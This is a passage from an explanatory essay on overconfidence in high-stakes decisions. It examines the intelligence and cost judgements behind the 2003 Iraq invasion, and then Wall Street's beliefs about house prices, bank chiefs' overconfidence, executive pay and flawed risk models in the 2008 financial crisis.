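| 30% | Invade, because 30 is more than 10 | Don't invade, because 30 is less than 60 |

A government that starts in the top left corner, exaggerating the threat and underestimating the cost of war, decides against invading only if it corrects both mistakes. If the true cost were 90, correcting the cost estimate alone would be enough to prevent the invasion. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted to treat even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe as a certainty. A government that follows this rule invades whenever the war costs less than 100, so better intelligence about the weapons would not change its decision.

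Bush and Blair may also have sounded more certain than they were. A week before Congress was due to vote on using force, the CIA released a public version of the October estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version opened by stating this as fact. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found other striking differences between the two versions. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports a Senate finding that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about weapons. Chilcot concluded that Blair's government had presented the threat with "a certainty that was not justified".

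Public exaggeration can affect a decision even though it is not evidence that leaders were overconfident in private. A more candid account would have given members of Congress and Parliament better reasons to vote against the war, even if Bush had learned nothing new from it. The WMD Commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Time's *No Holds Barred* pointed out that the commission did not rule on whether officials had then exaggerated those judgements.

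### Does the war need a psychological explanation?

Debs and Monteiro argue that one can explain the invasion without assuming that anybody was irrational, though they accept that American leaders held mistaken beliefs. In their account, the Americans could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi nuclear programme in time, and they expected a war against Iraq to do them much less harm than living alongside a nuclear-armed Saddam. The September 11 attacks made them more afraid of missing a threat. The same reasoning explains why they did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme but could have inflicted heavy losses with its conventional forces.

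Lake (2010) argues in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* that explaining the war requires psychology. The bargaining model treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Lake finds the model useful but insufficient, and he thinks leaders in Washington and Baghdad deceived themselves. In a later reply to Debs and Monteiro, he objected that uncertainty cannot explain the invasion, because everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. They answered that officials were not certain Saddam was building weapons but could not rule it out.

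Debs and Monteiro have the better argument about the weapons. Analysts who did not want war also thought that Iraq had them, and a frightened government might have invaded even if it thought the probability was fairly modest. Debs and Monteiro are less convincing about the occupation. Their explanation requires the Americans to have expected an easy war, and they base this on the victory of 1991. That victory was good evidence that the Americans would defeat the Iraqi army, but it was little help in predicting how hard Iraq would be to govern, because they had not occupied Baghdad. Lake argues that the administration thought only about removing Saddam and ignored the burden of running the country afterwards.

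Lake suspects that some of this neglect was deliberate, because an honest estimate of the cost would have reduced public support for the war. But Central Command's forecast of 5,000 troops was top secret, so planners there did not write it to persuade the public. They may have written it to please Rumsfeld, who had been pressing Franks for a smaller force. Rumsfeld's decision to stop reinforcements during the war suggests that he believed the optimistic forecasts himself, since he had little to gain from leaving the army short of troops.

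## The 2008 financial crisis: what Wall Street believed about house prices

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Millions of people lost their homes, and the banks and investors who had financed their loans lost hundreds of billions of dollars. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, during the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression.

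In August 2005, analysts at Lehman assigned probabilities to five possible paths for house prices. They gave a 5% chance to the worst path, which came close to what happened over the next three years.

### How home loans became securities

Securitization means pooling loans and selling investors claims on the payments. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, describe how it worked for home loans:

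1. A lender makes a loan to someone buying a house. If the borrower has a poor credit record, the loan is usually "subprime".
2. An investment bank puts about 2,000 such loans into a pool.
3. The bank sells securities that entitle their owners to the borrowers' payments. It divides these securities into slices, or "tranches". If borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the losses until nothing is left of it, then the next slice up does, and so on.
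4. Rating agencies grade each slice for safety. The top slice gets AAA, the best grade, while a slice near the bottom might get BBB.
5. A bank gathers 90 to 100 of the lower slices, mostly BBB, from different pools and divides them into slices again. The new security is a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and its top slices also get AAA.

The AAA slice of an ordinary pool was well protected, because the slices below it often made up more than 20% of the total. If the lender recovered half of each bad loan by selling the house, 40% of borrowers would have to lose their homes before the AAA slice lost money. Fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities that banks created in 2006 lost money, compared with about 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs from that year.

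CDOs did so much worse because the slices they held failed together. As an invented example, suppose a CDO contains 100 BBB slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice is safe unless more than 30 of them fail. The chance of more than 30 failing is less than one in a trillion if the slices fail independently, but 5% if they all fail whenever house prices fall across the country.

House prices mattered because a borrower who loses her job can sell her house and repay the loan, provided the house is worth more than she owes. Suppose she owes $190,000 on a house that cost $200,000. If its price has risen by 10%, she can sell it for $220,000 and the lender loses nothing. If its price has fallen by 20%, she can sell it for only $160,000 and the lender may lose $30,000 or more.

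Analysts could see this effect before the crash by comparing cities. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, by Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, quotes a bank's report from April 2006. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by only 6% since the loans were made, borrowers were behind on 20% of them. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%, borrowers were behind on only 2%.

### Did the insiders know?

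One account of why people made and bought these loans is that insiders knew the loans were bad and sold them anyway. In this account, mortgage brokers talked borrowers into loans they could not afford, bankers hid the defects inside complicated securities, and both collected their fees before the losses arrived. The documentary film *Inside Job* popularized this account, and the official inquiry leaned towards it. The rival account is that both the insiders and their customers believed house prices would keep rising.

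Foote and his co-authors favour the second. They point out that brokers did not generally trap borrowers with low payments that later jumped. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% had a higher one. Banks also openly labelled loans for which nobody had checked the borrower's income, and investors bought them anyway.

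The insiders also lost a great deal. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, the Swiss bank UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds that ran into trouble in 2007. The biggest winner was an outsider, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before and made $15 billion by betting against them.

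These losses make it unlikely that whole firms were knowingly committing fraud. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because a bank can lose billions even if some of its employees see the danger and keep quiet, or collect their bonuses before the crash.

Public statements are weaker evidence still. On 9 August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran a division of the insurer American International Group (AIG) that had insured CDOs against default, told investors it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario "that would see us losing $1 in any of those" transactions (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*). Thirteen months later the government had to rescue AIG. If Cassano meant what he said, he was extremely overprecise, because the cost of insuring BBB mortgage securities had been rising since the start of 2007. But he was talking to shareholders and had a strong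 reason to reassure them.

### The Lehman forecast

Lehman's analysts estimated what share of the money investors would lose on a pool of subprime loans from the second half of 2005 under each path of house prices. The last column shows how much each path adds to the expected loss.

| Lehman's scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
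| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% | 0.21% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% | 0.48% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.80% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% | 1.67% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% | 0.86% |
| Expected loss | | | | 6.0% |

If the meltdown had a 30% chance and the other scenarios kept their relative weights, the expected loss would be 8.9%. At 50% it would be 11.3%.

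Gerardi and colleagues found that house prices fell slightly faster over the next three years than in the meltdown scenario. Prices then kept falling instead of recovering. By 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on similar loans, not far above Lehman's 17.1%. The Lehman analysts therefore understood the loans quite well, and their main mistake was about house prices. Analysts at other banks made the same mistake, and most of them thought a 20% nationwide fall was impossible.

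In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's considered a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% on the coasts and 10% inland over two years, which was close to what happened. But it predicted losses of only 5.8% and no harm to any security rated BBB or better. Analysts at one bank objected that the losses would be more than twice as large.

The crash alone does not prove that Lehman's 5% was too low, and the bullish analysts had some evidence for their view. One bank noted in December 2005 that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. If all we know is that something has not happened in 33 years, a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace gives it about an 8% chance of happening at least once in the next three. On that record alone, a 5% chance of three years of steep falls was not obviously too low.

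But another bank's analysts pointed out that inflation-adjusted house prices had often fallen. Analysts also knew that prices had just risen faster than at any time in decades, so the calm years before the boom were a poor guide to what would follow it.

Analysts remained optimistic even after prices turned. In December 2006, JPMorgan's analysts announced "early stabilization signs" in the title of a report on house prices. In September 2007 they thought prices were near the bottom, but the title of their November report began with "UGLY!". These repeated errors are better evidence of overconfidence than the original 5%, although they are not independent of one another.

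Even a 5% chance of a meltdown should have alarmed the people who built CDOs. By Lehman's figures, a meltdown would cause massive losses on all but the safest slices of a typical mortgage pool, including the BBB slices that went into CDOs. The top slices of those CDOs therefore had roughly a 5% chance of disaster. By comparison, only 0.07% of the AAA mortgage securities that Standard & Poor's had rated between 1978 and 2004 had defaulted.

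Most CDO analysts looked at how BBB slices had behaved in the past, when few had failed at once, and did not ask what a national fall in house prices would do to the underlying loans. Mortgage analysts at UBS published research showing that even a small fall would wipe out the BBB slices, while their bank was creating and buying CDOs that depended on those slices. Foote and colleagues cannot explain why the mortgage analysts did not warn their colleagues, or why nobody listened if they did. NASA's engineers had also put the risk of losing a shuttle far higher than their managers did.

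### Reasonable people disagreed

Some economists predicted the crash. In 2002 Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, argued that a bubble was the only plausible explanation for high house prices. Prices had risen almost 30% after inflation since 1995, while rents had risen only about 10%. Robert Shiller compared the mood in 2005 to the stock market mania of 1999, and Paul Krugman warned of a bubble in *The New York Times*.

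Most economists did not agree with them, according to Gerardi, Foote and Willen, in *Reasonable People Did Disagree*. Some argued that low interest rates and other ordinary causes justified the prices, and most declined to take a side. Joshua Gallin, for example, found that when rents were low compared with prices, prices later tended to grow slowly, but he warned that the evidence was not strong enough to call this a sign of a bubble.

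The optimists included respected business school professors such as Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai, not just salesmen. Mayer had studied how loss aversion affects home sellers, so he did not assume that markets were always rational. Yet at the end of 2005 he called people who predicted a collapse "Chicken Littles". The Atlanta Fed's *Answering the bloggers* (2010), in which the same three authors reply to their critics, adds that large price rises do not always end in a crash. American house prices rose by 60% after inflation between 1942 and 1947 and then stayed high for decades.

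Krugman objected that the evidence "just screamed bubble". House prices had stayed roughly flat after inflation from the late 1940s to the mid-1990s, then risen between 1997 and early 2005 by 72% on one index and 41% on another. Paulson reasoned similarly. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini noticed that prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7% a year since, and concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. Gerardi, Foote and Willen say this logic would have earned the two men a zero in an undergraduate finance exam, because an asset's price need not return to its old trend. Like Robert Vansittart, who was right about Hitler, Paulson may have been right without having better arguments than the people who were wrong.

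Given the disagreement, someone in 2005 could reasonably expect prices to keep rising, but not be nearly certain that they wouldn't collapse. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 15% chance that the pessimists understood the market, and that the chance of a meltdown was 80% if they did and 3% if they didn't. The overall chance of a meltdown was then 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 3%, or about 15%. So even an analyst who thought the pessimists were probably wrong could have considered a meltdown three times as likely as Lehman did.

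That difference could easily have changed what investors bought. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a BBB slice earns its owner an extra $10 for every $100 invested if there is no meltdown and loses the whole $100 if there is one. On average, the owner gains $4.50 if the chance of a meltdown is 5% and loses $6.50 if it is 15%. The investment stops being worthwhile once the chance passes about 9%.

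If Wall Street had judged house prices better, there would therefore probably have been much less lending. Investors would have demanded higher interest or refused to buy, and many borrowers would not have received loans. This assumes that the people choosing the investments cared about the results for their firms, which depended partly on how the firms paid them.

### What the bankers did with their own money

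Cheng, Raina and Xiong studied what people on Wall Street believed about house prices by looking at the homes of those who worked with mortgage securities, rather than relying on what they said. Someone who expects house prices to crash should at least avoid buying more houses, whatever their employer pays them to do.

The researchers took names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and used public property records to trace the homes of 400 managers. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and their work included pricing mortgage securities. The researchers compared these managers with 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The share analysts worked for similar firms and also received bonuses. The researchers matched the lawyers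 to the managers by age and location, and used them to represent wealthy people in general.

The managers failed four tests of whether they had foreseen the crash: whether they sold homes before it, avoided buying more, earned better returns on their housing than the other groups, and bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes.

| Test | Securitization managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
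| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2004 to 2006 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners, 2004 to 2006 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Return from 2000 to 2010, compared with simply keeping the homes they owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004 to 2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4, up from 3.2 | 3.1, up from 2.9 | 3.3, up from 2.9 |

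(The first two rows add up the study's annual rates. In the last row, the earlier figures are for 2000 to 2003.)

The clearest difference was in buying. In 2005, after allowing for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the share analysts. The gap between the managers and the lawyers that year was smaller and could have been due to chance. The managers' returns were clearly worse than the share analysts' but not clearly worse than the lawyers'.

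Differences among the managers also count against the idea that insiders knew. People at firms that created and sold mortgage securities should have known the most about what was in them. Yet they did 7.2 points worse than if they had kept their original homes, while people at firms that bought the securities did 1.6 points worse. Managers also bought more than share analysts did, and the gap was wider in southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. But the Californian comparison involved only 52 people.

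The managers seem not to have expected a crash, although their bonuses had made them rich enough that they might have bought homes anyway. The average income they reported on mortgage applications rose by 37% between the two periods, compared with 16% for the share analysts. But if they had expected their bonuses to disappear, they would have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and on average they did not. They also sold many of their new homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs, which suggests that they had expected the boom to last. Nor did they borrow unusually large shares of the price, as they might have done if they meant to leave their lenders with the losses.

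Cheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing shares, although this would have been costly and imprecise. The mortgage applications probably understated the managers' incomes. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their decisions about their own homes reveal little about what they thought of subprime loans. In a summary for the website VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong add that their results do not contradict the evidence that bad incentives led to careless lending.

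The study is strong evidence against the claim that people in the business generally knew a national crash was coming. It compares averages, so a few of them may have known. It does not establish that the managers were overconfident. The study acknowledges that someone who had all of the managers' information and reasoned perfectly might still have missed the bubble. Whether the managers' optimism was warranted depends on the evidence about house prices, which called for more doubt than most analysts had.

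### Misreported loans

Even if the optimism about house prices was sincere, not everyone was honest about the loans. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin compared what banks told investors about loans with separate credit records. For 7 to 14% of the loans, the banks gave false information about how much of the house the borrower owned, often by leaving out a second loan on the same property. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar ones. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found that loans that were easier for lenders to sell also defaulted more often than similar loans, probably because the lenders had checked the borrowers less carefully.

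This evidence undermines the argument that investors knew what they were buying. Gerardi and colleagues, who blame the crisis mainly on house prices, also found that borrowers had taken on more debt relative to the value of their homes, and that this was partly hidden from investors. The investors' optimism therefore came partly from bad information rather than overconfidence.

However, the misreporting that Piskorski and his colleagues measured is too small to explain the size of the losses. If 7 to 14% of the loans in a pool default 70% more often than the rest, they raise the pool's total defaults by 5 to 10%. In Lehman's forecast, losses were three times as high in the meltdown scenario as in the base scenario. Piskorski and his colleagues measured only some kinds of misreporting, so the true effect was probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to matter as much as house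 prices did. Loans from 2006 defaulted more often on average than even the riskiest category of loans from 2004, which also suggests that lower standards were not the main problem.

Bankers who lied about loans could easily have believed that house prices would rise. A banker who was sure of this could tell himself that a hidden second loan would do no harm, because the borrower could always sell the house.

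The economist Brad DeLong raised a different objection to Foote and his co-authors, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015). He asked how ordinary borrowers were supposed to form sensible expectations about house prices, and whether they should be betting many times their wealth in a market where they had no chance of being "the smart money". A family that puts $10,000 into a $200,000 house loses its entire stake if the price falls by 5%. DeLong did not dispute that many people were too optimistic, but thought regulators should have protected borrowers from the consequences. He argued that the regulators who allowed these bets were still to blame, even though the professionals were wrong too.

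### Where the optimism came from

If beliefs about house prices drove the crisis, those beliefs still need explaining, and Foote and his co-authors admit that they cannot explain them. They suggest that low interest rates after the 2001 recession may have pushed prices up a little, and that people then expected the rise to continue and bid prices up further. But they do not know why this happened in the 2000s rather than at another time. They reject the popular explanation that new kinds of loans and securities caused the bubble, because most of these had existed for years. Banks had been making loans without checking incomes since the 1980s, for example. They think bubbles, like earthquakes, cannot be predicted, and that governments should make the financial system strong enough to survive the next bubble.

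"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" cannot explain why people in the mortgage securities business were optimistic about house prices, so it cannot rule out that incentives helped cause the optimism. It treats distorted beliefs and distorted incentives as rival explanations, but incentives can distort beliefs. People who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than people who bought the securities, which is what one would expect if some sellers believed prices would rise because they had an incentive to believe it. Optimists may also have been more likely to choose jobs selling the securities.

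Some of the optimism may have been justified. In *The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight*, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade find that the places where prices had risen and crashed the most also tended to recover the most strongly, and that by 2019 prices there had risen a lot over the whole period. They conclude that buyers had noticed real improvements in these places but became too optimistic about how much further prices would rise. On this view, people who bought in 2005 were partly right about the long run, but many had borrowed too much to keep their houses until prices recovered.

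The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer offer a more precise account of how such optimism can cause a crisis. In work with Robert Vishny, and later in their book *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018), they argue that people judge the future by the possibilities that come most easily to mind, so after years of rising house prices they neglect the chance of a national fall. Meanwhile, many investors want safe assets, and banks meet the demand by creating securities that are safe in every future people are considering.

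Suppose a security pays $100 unless house prices crash, in which case it pays $60, and a crash has a 5% chance. The security is worth $98 on average, but investors who ignore the risk of a crash will pay $100. Although they overpay by only $2, the security looks perfectly safe, so banks create huge amounts of it and investors borrow heavily to buy it. Then, after bad news, investors realize that house prices can fall. If they now put the chance of a crash at 30%, they value the security at $88, and those who wanted only safe assets all try to sell at once. The crisis can therefore begin before most of the losses have happened.

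The market for insurance against mortgage losses behaved much like this. House prices had begun to fall by the autumn of 2006, but the cost of insuring BBB mortgage securities hardly moved that year. That cost rose sharply in 2007, while the cost of insuring AAA securities showed no signs of trouble until that August. Lehman's analysts fit the theory less neatly, because they considered a crash and gave it a probability. But they did not discuss its consequences, even though their own tables pointed to widespread defaults.

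## The 2008 financial crisis: bank chiefs, pay and risk models

All American banks went through the same housing boom, but some suffered far more than others when it ended. Citigroup's shares lost 86% of their value between July 2007 and the end of 2008, while US Bancorp's lost 18%, according to figures quoted in *CEO overconfidence and bank systemic risk* by Liu, Le and Thompson. If overconfident chief executives caused much of the damage, the banks with the most overconfident ones should have taken the most risk before the crisis and lost the most during it. Researchers have tested this by comparing banks, which is more informative than looking only at those that failed.

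### Judging bank chiefs by their stock options

Banks pay their chiefs partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy the bank's shares later at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $50 and the shares trade at $100, a chief can cash in an option for a $50 profit. Waiting could bring more, but the shares could also fall, and the chief's job and much of their wealth already depend on the bank. A cautious person would usually take the money and invest it elsewhere. In 2005 the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate proposed classifying chiefs as overconfident if they keep such options. Studies of banks usually apply this label to chiefs who keep options when the shares are worth at least twice the fixed price. Many count only chiefs who have done so at least twice, to rule out inattention.

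The measure is meant to detect whether chiefs overestimated their bank's prospects, based on what they did with their own money. But chiefs might also keep options because they have good inside information, face restrictions on selling, want to reassure investors, or don't mind risk.

Kassner (2023), in *Taming Overconfident CEOs Through Stricter Financial Regulation*, checked whether inside information could explain the delay. In 405 cases, he compared keeping the options for another year with cashing them in and buying a broad range of American shares. Keeping them earned 2.2 percentage points more on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In the worst tenth of cases, it earned at least 33 percentage points less. Banks whose chiefs kept their options also published more positive annual reports, which suggests that the measure reflects optimism.

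However, an option can become this valuable only if the bank's shares have risen a lot. The measure therefore misses overconfident chiefs whose banks' shares did badly. It also tends to select chiefs whose banks did well in the boom, and some of those banks may have done well because they lent aggressively. Kassner allowed for earlier share returns in one of his tests, and his results barely changed.

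### Did their banks take more risk?

The best-known study is by Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*. They used the option measure to classify the chiefs of listed American banks between 1994 and 2009. They treated 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and 2007 to 2009 as crisis years, and the rest as normal years. Lin's *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, a summary by one of the researchers, gives these results:

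| | Overconfident chief | Other chief |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in loans, normal years | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in real estate loans, normal years | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Banks that replaced their chief, crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Banks that failed, crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

In normal years, the banks with overconfident chiefs also increased their leverage (their reliance on borrowed money) by about 5 percentage points a year more than the other banks did. When the crises came, more of their loans went bad, and their profits and share prices fell further.

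The difference in failures is less certain than the large difference in lending. The percentages are consistent with 14 failures in 135 cases and 5 in 120. With so few failures, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 5 to 10% of the time.

The study also leaves open whether the chiefs made their banks take risks or risk-loving banks hired confident chiefs. Lin reports that banks with overconfident chiefs before the 1998 crisis tended to have them again before 2007, despite the banks' losses, and suggests that some banks have an aggressive culture. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the same bank under different chiefs, or before and after its chief began to keep options. This removes the effect of a permanent culture, although a bank might still change its strategy and its chief at the same time.

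Liu and colleagues studied 164 American banking groups from 1994 to 2014. To estimate how badly each bank would suffer in a general crisis, they measured how much its shares fell on the stock market's worst 5% of days. The average fall was about 2.2% for banks whose chiefs were not overconfident, and an overconfident chief increased that fall by nearly 14%. Overconfident chiefs also increased their banks' holdings of mortgage securities without government backing, as a share of total assets, by about two-thirds.

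Liu and colleagues' evidence about losses in the crisis is much weaker. Banks with overconfident chiefs lost 37.7% of their market value on average, and the others lost 34.9%. The sample was only 108 banks, and their results varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When they judged the chiefs by the optimism of their annual reports instead of by their options, the typical (median) bank with an overconfident chief did slightly better than the others.

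Even if the gap is real, it explains little of the damage. If the 40 banks with overconfident chiefs had lost only as much as the other 68, the average loss would have been 34.9% instead of 35.9%. This calculation leaves out any harm that reckless banks did to the rest. It also assumes that no chief below the cutoff was overconfident. If nearly all bank chiefs were too sure that house prices would not collapse, comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

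### A contrary finding

Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017), in *Confidence and Overconfidence in Banking*, argue that moderately confident banks did more to cause the crisis than overconfident ones. They studied nearly 10,000 American banks, many too small to have shares on a stock exchange, so they could not use the option measure. Instead, they looked at how much each bank had set aside to cover bad loans, relative to its lending. They classed the tenth of banks with the smallest reserves by this measure as overconfident, the tenth with the largest as underconfident, and the rest as moderately confident. The moderately confident banks had the riskiest assets before the crisis and, the researchers say, the greatest losses during it.

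Some of their own results do not fit that last claim. Other things being equal, bad loans increased more at overconfident banks than at moderately confident ones in 2007 and 2008, and the overconfident banks did worse on profitability in 2008 and 2009.

Small reserves may also mean that a bank has reliable borrowers. Over the whole period, bad loans averaged 0.27% of lending at the "overconfident" banks, 0.36% at the moderately confident ones and 0.77% at the underconfident ones. The supposedly overconfident banks may therefore have been right to set aside less.

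Silipo and colleagues also object that the 36 banks with overconfident chiefs in Ho and colleagues' sample were too few to have caused the worst crisis since 1929. But a few very large banks can endanger all the others, as Lehman did when it went bankrupt, and Silipo and colleagues left investment banks such as Lehman out of their own study. Their evidence is more useful for showing that ordinary banks also took more risk during the boom.

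### Did stricter rules restrain overconfident chiefs?

Kassner found that between 2000 and 2007, the share prices of financial firms with overconfident chiefs were about 17% more volatile than those of similar firms. The difference disappeared between 2008 and 2017, when the government regulated finance more strictly, and partly returned in 2018 and 2019, after Congress had relaxed some of the rules.

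The crisis itself might have made overconfident chiefs more careful, even without new rules. To test this, Kassner compared large banks, which faced the strictest new rules, with smaller banks and other lightly regulated firms. The large banks were the only group in which the extra risk under overconfident chiefs clearly fell. This is fairly good evidence that regulation helped, perhaps by requiring risk committees and chief risk officers who could restrain a chief executive.

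Liu and colleagues, however, found no sign that the link between overconfidence and risk had changed after the crisis. They measured risk differently and their data ended in 2014, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, their finding makes it less certain that regulation solved the problem.

### Did pay reward bank chiefs for taking risks?

Bankers could have behaved recklessly without being overconfident if they got rich from risks while others bore the losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this explanation on 95 American banks and found little support for it.

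At the end of 2006, the average chief held $61.5 million of shares in their own bank. By the end of 2008, the average loss was $31.5 million and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no share sales in those two years, and a search found no transactions that would have protected them against a fall. Large cash bonuses and options did not predict worse results, but banks whose chiefs had more of their own money at stake did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these chiefs took risks in the mistaken belief that shareholders would benefit.

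Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that one must also count what executives took out before the crash. They examined the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Bear Stearns' James Cayne held shares worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and they were worth only $61 million when JPMorgan agreed to buy the bank in an emergency sale in March 2008. Lehman's Richard Fuld lost a similar amount on paper. But these were not their whole fortunes:

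| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |

Both teams took out far more than their holdings had been worth in 2000, and they kept their bonuses when the firms collapsed.

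In an invented example, a chief owns $30 million of the bank's shares. A cautious strategy brings a bonus of $2 million a year. A risky strategy brings $10 million, but each year there is a 10% chance that the bank collapses, in which case the chief gets no bonus and loses the shares. In any one year the risky strategy is worth $6 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30), so the chief chooses it knowing the risk. If the bank collapses in the eighth year, the chief has received $70 million in bonuses and lost $30 million of shares, a net gain of $40 million, compared with $16 million from eight cautious bonuses.

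This chief understood the risk, although the lost shares alone would suggest otherwise. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the 2008 collapse, since executives who foresaw it would have sold all their shares. But executives can know they are running a serious risk of disaster without foreseeing when it will come.

Bebchuk and colleagues chose two banks that failed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz have broader evidence because they compare many banks, and their finding about bonuses counts against a simple version of the argument that pay encouraged recklessness. But neither study shows how large the executives thought the risks were. Bebchuk and colleagues say the executives may have failed to recognize the risks. Their evidence shows only that pay could have encouraged reckless decisions, and perhaps also the beliefs that justified them.

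### The expectation of rescue

A bank can still be unsafe when its chief's interests match those of its shareholders, because shareholders can gain from excessive risk too. Suppose a bank has $5 of its shareholders' money and $95 of borrowed money, and makes a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $20. The bet loses $5 on average. But if it fails, the shareholders lose only their $5, and the lenders lose the other $15. If it succeeds, the shareholders gain the full $10, so on average they gain $2.50.

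Lenders therefore have reason to refuse to fund such bets, or to charge more for them, but they have less reason if they expect the government to repay them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz discuss earlier research suggesting that deposit insurance has this effect when its price does not reflect how much risk each bank takes. Lenders to very large banks might also have expected a rescue because the failure of such a bank would do so much harm.

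This could explain why banks whose chiefs owned more shares did worse, even if those chiefs weren't overconfident. However, the expectation of rescue explains cheap borrowing better than it explains the chiefs' own losses. A government can repay a bank's lenders while the bank's shareholders lose nearly everything, as happened at Bear Stearns. Chiefs who expected such a rescue still had good reason to sell their shares if they thought the bank was about to fail.

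### The 25-standard-deviation loss

In August 2007 a Goldman Sachs hedge fund announced that it had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." The fund traded shares, not mortgages, but his remark became a famous example of faith in bad models.

A standard deviation is a measure of how far results typically stray from their average. Many risk models assume that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, on which large moves are extremely rare. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often losses of different sizes should occur if this is true:

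| Loss, in standard deviations | How often to expect a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| 2 | One trading day in 44 |
| 3 | Once in about 3 years |
| 5 | Once in about 14,000 years |
| 7 | Once in about 3 billion years |
| 25 | Once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The universe is only about 14 billion years old, so several such losses in one week show that the model was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Two of its partners blamed the collapse on a 10-standard-deviation event. Suppose someone had thought there was only a one in 10 billion chance that the bell curve was wrong, and that if it was, such a loss would happen on one day in 10,000. After one such loss, the odds that the bell curve was wrong would be more than a billion to one.

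Extreme losses can look this unlikely when modellers estimate the standard deviation from a calm period. *WARNING* (2010) describes a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007. Based on the strategy's behaviour in 2006, a loss that large should have happened once every 6.4 billion years. But using a longer or more volatile sample might not fix the model. If the true standard deviation was five times Goldman's estimate, a 25-standard-deviation loss was really a 5-standard-deviation loss, which would still be expected only once in 14,000 years under a bell curve.

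These models were overprecise, but Viniar's remark does not prove that he believed them. A finance chief who has just lost clients' money has an obvious reason to call the loss a freak event. The economist John Kay notes that Viniar's successor reported a "20-plus standard deviation" move when Switzerland stopped pegging its currency to the euro in 2015. By then the bank had ample reason to distrust such figures.

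### Loans that fail together

For mortgage securities, the most important assumption was how many would fail at once. The CDO in the earlier example has a top slice that is safe unless more than 30 of the 100 slices it holds fail. In that example, the 100 slices failed either independently or all together, but real slices usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing slump. In the table, each slice's overall chance of failing stays at 5%, and only its chance of failing in a slump changes.

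| Chance that each slice fails in a slump | Chance that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|
| 5%, the same as in normal times | Less than one in a trillion |
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 4.9% |

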